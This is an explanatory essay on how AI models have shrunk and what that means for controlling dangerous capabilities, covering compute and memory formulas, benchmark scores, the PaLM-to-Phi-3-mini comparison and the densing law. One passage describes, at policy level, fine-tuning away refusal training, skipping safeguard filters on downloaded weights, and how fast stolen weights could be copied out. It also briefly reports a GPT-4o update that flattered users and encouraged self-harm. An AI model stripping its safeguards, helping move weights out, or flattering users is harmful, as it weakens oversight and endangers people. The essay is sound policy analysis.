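# Shrinking AI models and the control of dangerous capabilities

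## Model size, benchmarks and the points at which access can be controlled

A large language model is a computer program that continues text a small piece at a time, which lets it answer questions. For several years the surest way to get a better model was to build a bigger one, and only a few organisations could afford to train the best models or had enough hardware to run them. Much smaller models now match the scores of those early large models on many standard tests. This helps anyone who wants a capable model on a laptop, but it is a problem for governments, because most plans for keeping a dangerous model from people who would misuse it depend on the model being expensive or large. How much this weakens those plans depends on what has shrunk: the model itself, the computation used to train it, or the computation it uses to answer.

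### Parameters, weights and tokens

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It produces each new token through a long calculation on the preceding ones, mostly multiplication and addition. The adjustable numbers in that calculation are the model's *parameters*, which start out more or less random. During training, software feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next token with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the parameters hold what the model has learned.

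The *weights* are the file containing those values. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study of open release, identifies this file as the component that matters most for governance, because anyone who has it can run and change the model without the training data or the developer's permission. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. A *frontier model* is one whose performance is at or near the best available at the time, whether or not its weights are public.

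People usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, but some models have two such numbers. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every parameter is used to process every token. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, much of the network consists of parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, uses two experts per token (*Mixtral of Experts*, 2024). The *total parameters* are all those in the file, and they normally all have to be in memory because the next token may need any of them. The *active parameters* are those used for a single token, and they determine the amount of arithmetic. A model with 100 billion total and 10 billion active parameters (invented figures) therefore needs about as much memory as a dense model with 100 billion parameters, but only about as much arithmetic per token as one with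 10 billion.

### Two formulas

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) explains where the 6 comes from. To make a prediction, the model does 2 operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds 4 more. The estimate leaves out attention, the step that relates the tokens of a passage to one another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, puts attention at typically less than 10 percent of the total.

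When each token uses only some of a model's parameters, only those parameters count toward training compute. The GPT-3 paper gives the example of T5-Small, which has 60 million parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. Each token passes through only half of the parameters, so the factor drops from 6 to 3 FLOP per parameter per token, and the total is 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) states that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, a more recent small model, has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. By the formula, this took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, the same as training a model ten times larger on a tenth of the tokens. A small model can therefore take as much compute to train as a much larger one, so falling parameter counts don't prove that training compute is falling.

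*Inference compute* is the arithmetic that a finished model uses to produce its answers. It takes about 2 operations per active parameter for each token, so Phi-3-mini needs roughly 7.6 billion operations per token and a dense model of 540 billion parameters needs about 1.1 trillion. But the number of tokens varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, attributes much of the recent progress to "reasoning" systems, which use more computation because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. If Phi-3-mini writes about 142 tokens for each one the larger model writes, the two use the same amount of inference compute, though Phi-3-mini still fits on a far smaller machine.

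Whether it fits is the business of the other formula:

memory for the weights ≈ parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. At that precision, the 540 billion parameters of Google's 2022 model PaLM take up about 1.08 terabytes (TB). Stored at half a byte each, Phi-3-mini's 3.8 billion parameters take up about 1.9 gigabytes (GB), less than many film files.

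The half byte comes from *quantization*, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values and a 4-bit number only 16, so each parameter has to be rounded, usually with a scaling factor for each small group of parameters to keep the rounded values near the originals. Rounding introduces small errors. The loss of accuracy is often slight at 8 bits and tends to grow as the number of bits falls. A 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 GB at 16 bits but only 3.5 GB at 4 bits. *LLM in a flash* (2023) estimates that a phone could run such a model with under 2 GB of working memory if it left part of the weights in storage and fetched them as needed.

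Better models account for only part of this reduction in size. The 1.08 TB file is about 568 times the size of the 1.9 GB file. A factor of 142 comes from having fewer parameters, and the remaining factor of 4 comes from quantization, which anyone could apply to PaLM too. Actual memory use is somewhat higher than the formula gives, because a running model also has to store intermediate results for the text so far.

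### What the test scores measure

This would not matter for security if small models were less capable than large ones. The claim that they have caught up rests on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Two benchmarks come up repeatedly.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 academic and professional subjects. Students collected its 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice papers for medical and graduate-school examinations. One question describes a patient with low blood calcium after a thyroid operation, and the test-taker must identify which blood vessel the surgeon damaged. In another, the test-taker must decide whether a salesman can recover damages after he ignores a "no trespassing" sign and is hurt by explosives under the driveway. Each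 question has four options, so random guessing scores 25 percent. Non-specialists recruited online scored 34.5 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8 percent, using the scores of top test-takers in the underlying exams and educated guesses where they had no data.

Guessing makes low scores on MMLU look better than they are. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, which is what a model would get if it could answer about a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest. The first paper on MMLU, by Hendrycks and colleagues, already showed that beating chance didn't require a very large model. GPT-3's smaller versions, up to 13 billion parameters, scored no better than chance, but UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model with extra training on other question-and-answer sets, scored 48.9 percent, higher than the GPT-3 model sixteen times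 its size.

GPQA Diamond is harder. David Rein and colleagues had specialists in biology, physics and chemistry write 448 graduate-level questions that a web search would not easily settle. A typical question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states, and the test-taker has to pick which of four energy differences would let an observer tell the states apart. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the Diamond subset keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-expert checkers got wrong. Random guessing again scores 25 percent.

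The often-quoted human scores on GPQA, 65 percent for experts and 34 percent for skilled non-experts with more than half an hour of web access per question, are for the full set of 448 questions. For Diamond, Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a page from a public library of test code, lists an expert baseline of 69.7 percent, and OpenAI uses 70. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 39 percent in November 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92 percent two years later. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is now 96.3 percent, by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* describes GPQA as clearly saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the top for the test to tell them apart.

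A test that frontier models have saturated can still be used to measure *lag*, the time between a frontier model reaching a given score and a cheaper, smaller or open-weight model reaching it. Researchers interested in model size also use *capability density*, the number of parameters a reference model would need for a given score divided by the number the model actually has. If the reference model would need 40 billion parameters and the model has 4 billion, its density is 10. Both measures share the weaknesses of the test they use. Answering biology exam questions is quite different from making a pathogen, and a model can match another on MMLU while being worse at nearly everything else.

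### Nonproliferation, nuclear and digital

In nuclear policy, nonproliferation means limiting the number of states (and, more recently, terrorist groups) with nuclear weapons. Its main instrument is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers promise to work toward disarmament. Controls are workable because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large, specialised plants that inspectors and intelligence services have some chance of finding. Governments that supply the equipment also restrict its export.

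In AI, *nonproliferation* means limiting the number of actors who can build, obtain or run a dangerous model. People working on AI policy looked for an equivalent of enriched uranium, and advanced chips were the obvious candidate. They are physical objects, few companies can make them, and a large training run needs thousands of them. The United States began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022.

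The analogy between uranium and chips fails once a model is trained. Uranium in one bomb isn't available for another, so its scarcity limits the number of bombs. Chips are similarly scarce during training, but the finished model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy.

### Four places to say no

Access to a dangerous model can be restricted at four points: the supply of chips, the training run, the weights file, and the servers of the company that runs it.

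Chip controls work best on models that need many chips. Just holding PaLM's 1.08 TB of weights would take fourteen data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each. Phi-3-mini runs on a phone, as its developers showed, so controls on data-centre chips would not stop people from running it.

Training runs are a natural target for control because large ones are conspicuous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Lawmakers can set a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which legal duties or restrictions apply. A smaller model's training run can fall below the threshold and may go unnoticed. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, a plausible rate for recent hardware, a run of Phi-3-mini's size would take about three weeks on 100 chips. *Distillation*, training a smaller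 model on the outputs of a larger one, can further reduce the compute needed by anyone who can query the larger model.

A company can also keep a model's weights file private and guard it against theft. Shrinking the model weakens this protection, because a smaller file is easier to steal and the thief needs less equipment to use it.

Finally, a company can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let customers send requests to the model. It can then screen those requests, check who its customers are, and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. These controls depend on customers having no alternative, and someone with a comparable model on their own machine doesn't need the company's.

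Shrinking models directly weakens two of the four controls, those on chips and on training runs, whatever any one company decides. Controls on the file of weights and on access work as well for a small model as for a large one until someone releases the weights, steals them, or trains an equivalent model.

### Stealing the file

An intruder inside a company's network who can send data out at 100 megabits per second, the speed of a decent office connection, would need a day to copy PaLM's 1.08 TB but only 152 seconds to copy the 1.9 GB file. The shorter transfer could pass for an ordinary video upload. A day of steady outflow gives a security team time to notice, and a cap on outgoing traffic could extend the transfer to weeks.

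The comparison slightly overstates how much size protects large models, since the intruder could quantize PaLM to 4 bits before sending it and finish in six hours. It is also relevant only if the small file is worth stealing. Thieves would most want the most capable closed models, and if those stay large, their size will continue to protect them.

That protection may matter, because the others are patchy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some developers have committed to securing their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitment, and that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. It also says that no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. I don't find that very reassuring, because companies have reasons not to publicise a theft and may not detect one.

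### Why open release is permanent

Most of the dangerous models that spread would not have to be stolen, because developers publish weights on purpose. They have good reasons to do so. Outside researchers can study the model, hospitals can run it without sending patient data to anyone, and people can adapt it to languages that the large companies neglect. But developers cannot take the weights back once they have published them.

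Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. If they had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published that August, OpenAI could not have withdrawn the copies already in use, and users were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, can take a file down, which stops casual users but doesn't remove the copies other people have saved. A developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse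 of open-weight models as a shared international concern because copies are easy to make and easily cross borders.

The safeguards on a company's servers are not included when someone downloads a model. Many of them are separate programs that read each request or answer and block the harmful ones. A developer can publish such a filter with the weights, but the user can choose not to run it. Licence terms are little more effective. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's models although the licence explicitly forbade it.

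Training a model to refuse harmful requests puts a safeguard in the weights, so it stays with the model when the weights are copied. But a determined owner can soon remove it by training the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have modified specifically to disable safeguards. By the compute formula, this extra training takes compute in proportion to the model's size, so safeguards are also easiest to remove from small models.

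The more promising idea is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which this was ten times more effective at preventing harmful retraining than defences added afterwards. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has markedly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, but that it does little about general tendencies such as toxicity, and that one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss didn't work. Defenders need skills like finding software flaws as much as attackers do, and nobody yet knows how to remove only the harmful part of such skills.

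## From PaLM to Phi-3-mini: the 142-fold reduction on MMLU

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), is the source of a much-repeated figure for how far language models have shrunk. It reports that the smallest model to score above 60 percent on MMLU in 2022 was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. By 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had passed the same mark with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025), a summary for general readers, lists this first among its ten takeaways, and Scientific American also reported it.

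The two models' scores are closer than "above 60 percent" suggests. PaLM scored 69.3 percent, and Microsoft reports about 69 percent for Phi-3-mini. The problem is the choice of PaLM as the starting point.

### The model Stanford left out

In March 2022 DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, announced Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reported that it scored 67.5 percent on MMLU. Chinchilla was nearly eight times smaller than PaLM and scored within two points of it, so PaLM was not the smallest model of 2022 to pass 60 percent. The reduction from Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, is about 18-fold, and the true figure is lower still if a smaller model than Chinchilla passed 60 percent that year. Chinchilla's omission is odd, because Stanford's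 chapter mentions it on the next page as one of Google's 2022 models.

Adding Chinchilla to Stanford's chart also changes when most of the shrinking happened. The chart runs from PaLM through Meta's LLaMA-65B, Llama 2 34B and Mistral 7B to Phi-3-mini, and its largest single drop is the first, from 540 billion parameters to 65 billion. If the chart starts with Chinchilla instead, the first drop is only from 70 billion to 65 billion, and *LLaMA* (2023) reports a score of 63.4 percent for LLaMA-65B, lower than Chinchilla's. Small models did improve very quickly, but almost all the real progress came in the fourteen months between February 2023 and April 2024, when the record fell by a factor of 17, from 65 billion parameters to 3.8 billion.

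A rate calculated from only two models depends heavily on which two are chosen. A 142-fold fall in two years means the required size halved every three and a half months, while an 18-fold fall means it halved about every six. Researchers have since estimated the rate from many models at once, which is more reliable.

The record for "smallest model above 60 percent" depends partly on the exact cutoff and on which sizes companies happened to train. DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher scored exactly 60.0 percent, so it doesn't count. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored 53.7 percent, and Google trained no version between that one and the full 540 billion, though a PaLM with 200 billion parameters might well have passed.

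### Why the models of 2022 were so large

Chinchilla came out of an experiment on how best to use a fixed amount of training compute. With the same compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to find the best split. In one part of the study, they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the size of the model within each, and measured the *loss*, which is how badly a model predicts the next token. At every budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too little capacity and larger ones were trained on too little text.

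They summarised the results in a formula:

loss ≈ E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little training text. A, B, α and β are constants the researchers fitted to their runs. With a fixed budget, a larger N means a smaller D, so shrinking one penalty makes the other grow.

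The best balance was to increase model size and the amount of training text at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should use a model about three times as large and about three times as much text. OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters and normally falls during a run. The OpenAI researchers used the same learning-rate schedule for every model and judged shorter training by the loss partway through, before the rate had come down. This made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length, which biased the recommendation toward larger models.

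*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 training tokens per parameter. Google trained PaLM on about 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 per parameter. By this rule, the same compute would have been better spent training a model of about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens. PaLM was nearly four times too large for its compute, so part of the 142-fold reduction came from correcting that mistake.

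DeepMind tested the idea by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 7.5 points higher on MMLU, doing better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only these two comparable runs at large scale, but the result has held up well enough for developers to adopt the rule as a reference point.

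### Size fell faster than training compute

The next table compares PaLM and Chinchilla with Phi-3-mini and LLaMA-13B, one of Meta's smaller models from 2023. The compute figures come from the usual formula.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 69.3 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 67.5 |
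| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 77 | 7.8 × 10²² | 46.9 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 868 | 7.5 × 10²² | 69 |

From PaLM to Phi-3-mini, the number of parameters fell 142-fold, but training compute fell only 34-fold, because Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini on about 600 times as much text per parameter. From Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini, parameters fell 18-fold and training compute about 8-fold. Inference compute per token fell in proportion to the number of parameters, since all of these models are dense.

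Between Chinchilla and Phi-3-mini, the memory needed to run a model at this level shrank by a factor more than twice as large as the computation needed to train one. Controls that depend on people lacking the hardware to run a model therefore weakened faster than controls that depend on them being unable to train one.

Prices fell further than model sizes. Scientific American reports that the price of using a model that scores just over 60 percent on MMLU was about $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and later fell to 7 cents, a drop of more than 280-fold. Prices also reflect better chips and competition between sellers, so they're a poor guide to how much models themselves have shrunk.

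### Why developers train small models for so long

Phi-3-mini was trained on 868 tokens per parameter, 43 times what the Chinchilla rule recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the rule's 20 tokens per parameter is the best choice only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed *training* budget. The rule doesn't account for the model's use after training, so Microsoft didn't make a mistake by exceeding it.

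Following the rule, Microsoft would have used Phi-3-mini's training compute to train a model with 25 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. If trained on the same kind of text, that model would probably have predicted text better. But it would have needed more than six times as much arithmetic as Phi-3-mini for every token it processed. At 4 bits per parameter, it would also have taken up 12.5 GB, too much for most phones, compared with 1.9 GB for Phi-3-mini.

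How soon the saving matters depends on how heavily the model is used. Each token takes about three times as much arithmetic in training as in use, so a model's total inference compute overtakes its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Phi-3-mini, that is about 10 trillion tokens. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the energy used to serve a widely deployed model can, within months, exceed the energy used to train it.

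Developers of open-weight models have another reason to train for longer. They pay for training once, while users pay for inference on their own machines, so extra training benefits everyone who downloads the weights, including people the developers would rather not help.

Long training has limits, though. In the loss formula, more text shrinks only the third term, and each additional trillion tokens shrinks it by less than the one before. The penalty for having few parameters doesn't change. So the amount of text can't fully explain Phi-3-mini's score, and the table gives good reason to doubt that it explains even most of it. LLaMA-13B took about the same training compute as Phi-3-mini and has more than three times as many parameters, yet it scored 22 points lower on MMLU.

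### What Microsoft put in the training data

Some of those 22 points come from further training. Microsoft also trained Phi-3-mini to follow instructions, while the LLaMA-13B score is for a model without that step. UnifiedQA's early success on MMLU had shown how much extra training on questions and answers can help. Microsoft attributes the rest of the gain to its training data.

The Phi-3 team trained the model on heavily filtered web pages and *synthetic data*, which is text generated by other language models. Training had two phases. The first used mostly web text to teach general knowledge and language. The second combined even more strictly filtered web pages with synthetic text meant to teach logical reasoning and specialised skills.

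The Phi-3 team filtered its training data to suit a small model. The Phi-3 technical report gives the example of a web page with the score of one English Premier League football match. Such a page might be good training data for a frontier model, which has room for it. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters, the team preferred to drop such pages and keep ones that might improve reasoning.

This choice weakens the model's factual recall. The Phi-3 Technical Report says the model lacks the capacity to store much factual knowledge, citing its low score on the trivia test TriviaQA, and suggests connecting it to a search engine. The weakness is less visible on MMLU, because many of its questions reward reasoning and the correct answer is always among the four options.

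A smaller model can recall more facts than a larger one. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as its Gopher but was trained on more text. After seeing five worked examples, Chinchilla answered 73.2 percent of one set of TriviaQA questions correctly, while Gopher answered 63.6 percent. Gopher evidently had far more capacity than its training text could fill. In a model as small as Phi-3-mini, capacity does limit recall, according to the "Phi-3 Technical Report".

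Synthetic data also complicates the compute figures. The 7.5 × 10²² FLOP for Phi-3-mini covers its own training but not the compute used by other models to generate part of its training data. Suppose that a model with 100 billion active parameters had generated a tenth of the 3.3 trillion tokens (the model size and the share are invented). At 2 operations per active parameter for each token, this would have taken 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, almost as much as the training run. Training that model would have taken far more compute, though its developer can spread this over many other uses.

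This makes the 34-fold fall in training compute look somewhat better than it was. It also means that anyone repeating Microsoft's work needs access to a capable larger model or a copy of text that such a model has generated. The text is more worrying for nonproliferation, because a dataset is as easy to copy as a weights file.

Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that synthetic text can make up for a shortage of real text in the main phase of training. Mixing the two can speed up training five- to tenfold in some cases, but the final model is no better than one trained on real text. Training on synthetic text alone has worked for small models and narrow tasks. This fits the Phi-3 approach quite well, but gives little reason to expect that it would shrink a frontier model.

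### Leaked test questions

A high score can also mean that the test questions were in the model's training data, which is called *contamination*. MMLU is an obvious candidate because students collected its questions from free websites, and a developer who copies much of the web will probably copy some of those sites. Filtering for educational text, as Microsoft did, makes exam questions more likely to stay in the data.

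Test questions can also enter the training data through synthetic text. If the model that writes the exercises has trained on MMLU questions, it may produce reworded versions of them. Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training text for passages that match the test, which can easily miss a paraphrase. Outsiders can't run this search on Phi-3-mini at all, because Microsoft has not published the training data.

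The Stanford index for 2025 cites work by the data company Scale, which found significant contamination in many models' results on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The index also notes that independent testers sometimes get lower scores than developers report, but it assumes in its own charts that company figures are accurate.

Still, only extensive leakage would undo the claim about Phi-3-mini. If its true MMLU score were 60 percent and it answered every leaked question correctly, it would need to have memorised more than a fifth of the test to reach 69 percent. A leak of a few percent of the questions would add only a point or two. Contamination could well explain a narrow gap between two small models, but it is a less convincing explanation for a 22-point lead over LLaMA-13B.

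A more serious concern is that Microsoft's data may have made Phi-3-mini good at exams in general. Text full of clear explanations and exercises resembles MMLU in style, and a model trained on a lot of it may do better on the test than on messier tasks. A search for leaked questions wouldn't detect this effect, which doesn't involve cheating. Equal MMLU scores are therefore weak evidence that Phi-3-mini could replace PaLM on other tasks.

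### The same comparison in 2026

Stanford has not continued the series. The sections on overall trends and language in the technical chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* have no chart of the smallest model above a given score. In place of MMLU, the chapter now shows results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more than 12,000 questions and ten answer options instead of four. The top fifteen models all score above 87 percent on it, so this test also has little room left to measure improvement.

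The closest recent version of the claim concerns OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Stanford HAI says that it performs comparably on several benchmarks to Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. "Comparably" is generous for one of those benchmarks, a 2025 mathematics competition for American school students. The accompanying chart gives OLMo 3 a score of 78.1 percent and Grok 4 a score of 92.7 percent, so the small model got about three times as many answers wrong.

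Two open-weight models make a closer pair. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-9B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 9 billion. On the model's download page, Alibaba's Qwen team lists these scores for the two:

| Test | Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 81.7 | 80.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 82.5 | 80.8 |
| AA-LCR (questions on long documents) | 63.0 | 50.7 |
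| HMMT, February 2025 (competition mathematics) | 83.2 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 65.6 | 82.7 |

Alibaba published both columns and has an interest in the result. Its model's lead on GPQA Diamond is about three questions out of 198, which could easily be chance. Chance matters less on MMLU-Pro, which has thousands of questions, but Stanford HAI estimates that rewording the prompt can move a score by about 2 points, more than the gap between these two models. Both results are best read as ties. A tie is still impressive for a model with one-thirteenth of the parameters, but gpt-oss-120b leads by 17 points on programming, which is more relevant for anyone worried about cyberattacks.

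The comparison of sizes also depends on which parameters one counts. gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 5.1 billion parameters for each token, while Qwen3.5-9B uses all 9 billion and so needs about 1.8 times as much arithmetic per token. The advantage of Qwen3.5-9B is that it needs less memory. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 4.5 GB, which an ordinary laptop can hold, while those of gpt-oss-120b take up about 59 GB. Benchmark scores alone don't show which model uses less inference compute for a whole answer, because that also depends on how many reasoning tokens each one writes.

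An even smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, is about the size of Phi-3-mini. The Qwen team reports that it scores 76.2 percent on GPQA Diamond, nearly twice the 39 percent that Rein and colleagues, who created the test, reported for GPT-4 in November 2023. Small models have kept improving on this kind of question since Stanford's chart ended.

Training compute has not necessarily fallen along with model size. Stanford HAI reports that leading models now train on tens of trillions of tokens. Training a 9-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost two-thirds as much as PaLM used, even though the model would be 60 times smaller.

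## The densing law: how fast the parameters needed for a given score have fallen

A rate taken from two models can be badly wrong, as Stanford's choice of PaLM showed. To get a more reliable rate, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing measured dozens of open-weight models on one scale. They released a preprint in December 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in November 2025. According to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, the highest capability density among open-weight models doubled about every 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025. The researchers call this the *densing law*, after Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

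A model's density is the size of a reference model with the same score divided by the model's actual size. The actual size is usually public, but the reference size is harder to determine because nobody has trained a reference model of every possible size.

### How the team measured density

The team first trained its own family of reference models, all with fewer than a billion parameters, on varying amounts of text. It used these runs to fit a formula for loss, this time measured on the answers to benchmark questions:

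loss ≈ a / N^α + b / D^β

The two terms are the same size and data penalties as in the Chinchilla formula, with constants fitted to the new runs.

A loss is not yet a test score, so the team fitted an S-shaped curve to connect the two:

score ≈ floor + range / (1 + e^(s × (loss − m)))

The floor is roughly the score a model gets by guessing, and the range is the difference between the floor and the best attainable score. A model whose loss equals m scores halfway between the floor and that best score, and s sets how steep the curve is.

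To measure someone else's model, the team works backwards. It takes the model's score, reads off the matching loss, and solves the first formula for N:

effective size = (a / (loss − b / D₀^β))^(1/α)

density = effective size / actual size

D₀ is the amount of text on which the imaginary reference model trains, and the team fixed it at 1 trillion tokens.

Here is an example with invented constants. A model with 4 billion parameters scores 62.5 percent on a four-option test, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Suppose this halfway point corresponds to a loss of 0.5, and training on 1 trillion tokens leaves a data penalty of 0.1. The size penalty is therefore 0.4. If that penalty is 1 / N^0.3, with N in billions, a reference model would need 2.5^(1/0.3), or about 21, billion parameters to match the score. Dividing that by the model's actual 4 billion gives a density of about 5.3.

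### A doubling about every hundred days

The team then plotted density against release date and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density reached so far:

ln(highest density) = A × days + B

The preprint covered 29 models and reported a slope A of about 0.007 a day. Density doubles when its logarithm rises by ln 2, or 0.693, so the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.007, or about 99 days, which the preprint gives as 3.3 months. An earlier draft had a slope of 0.0073, which gives 95 days. The journal version covered 51 models, with several more months of releases, and reported a slightly longer doubling time of 3.5 months.

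The individual models fit this reasonably well. Meta's first LLaMA models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1. Google's Gemma-2-9B, released sixteen months later, reached about 3. A thirtyfold rise is about five doublings, so each took a little over three months.

The rate rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Using MMLU alone, the team fitted one line to models released before ChatGPT and another to later ones. The earlier line had a slope of 0.0048, a doubling every 144 days. The researchers attribute the acceleration to more investment and to the release of many good small models that other groups could build on. If that's right, the "law" reflects how much effort developers were putting in, and the trend could slow if they lost interest or ran out of easy improvements.

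Moore's law speeds up this trend only slightly. The team combined its own 99-day doubling time with an estimate that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 2.1 years. It concluded that the effective size of the largest model a fixed budget can run doubles about every 88 days.

### How far to trust the rate

The reference models are very small, and the team uses them to estimate what models of tens or hundreds of billions of parameters would do. Small errors in the exponent cause large errors at those sizes. In the example above, changing α from 0.3 to 0.25 leaves the prediction for a 1-billion-parameter model unchanged but raises the effective size from 21 billion to 39 billion parameters and the density from 5.3 to 9.8. For models of a given size, an error like this would also shorten the estimated doubling time from 3.3 months to about 2.8.

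The team checked part of the extrapolation. It fitted the S-shaped curve from loss to score using models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and the curve then correctly predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions. This supports the curve, but it doesn't test the formula that connects size to loss, which is the one that contains the exponent.

Fixing the reference models' training text at 1 trillion tokens causes a different problem. Meta trained its first LLaMA models on up to 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, so some of the rise in density comes from developers paying for longer training. The Tsinghua researchers acknowledge this and name more and better training data as the main causes of the rise. Density is a fair measure for someone who wants to know what fits on a phone, but it does not measure how cheap models have become to train.

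The assumption also fails for very good models. With 1 trillion tokens, the data penalty in the example stays at or above 0.1 no matter how large the reference model is. As a model's loss approaches 0.1, its effective size goes to infinity. The S-curve makes the problem worse because it is nearly flat at the top, so one more correct answer there can correspond to a large difference in loss.

Fitting the line only to record-holders makes the trend look cleaner than it is. Each new record is higher than the last, so the line must slope upward. Each model's density also depends partly on luck, and as companies release more models, the luckiest one tends to be luckier. I expect this to exaggerate the rate somewhat, though luck alone can't plausibly produce a thirtyfold rise.

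The team used five benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and developers aim for high scores on this kind of benchmark. To limit the problem, the researchers measured only base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions. They concede that many developers now mix instruction-following material into the main training phase. Other tests can give very different results. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which tested rare facts, found no gain per parameter over time.

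The researchers also have a stake in the result, because they develop MiniCPM, a series of small models for phones and laptops. The university's announcement of the law promotes the series. MiniCPM-3-4B was one of the densest models in the preprint, but Google's Gemma-2-9B was about as dense, so the trend doesn't depend on the team's own model.

I think the densing law is decent evidence that small models improved very quickly from 2023 to early 2025. It is much weaker evidence for the university's claim that every 3.5 months a model with half the parameters can match the *current best* models. The trend line runs through the densest models, which are often small. Llama-3.1-405B was among the strongest open-weight models at the time of the analysis, but it wasn't the densest. Nobody has shown that a model with half the parameters can match a frontier model 3.5 months later, and frontier models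 are the ones that governments worry about most.

### Compressing a model usually lowered its density

Small models may have improved because developers compressed large ones. Two common ways to do this are distillation and *pruning*, which deletes the parts of a network that seem to contribute least. If those parts are mostly unneeded, the remaining network should have a higher density.

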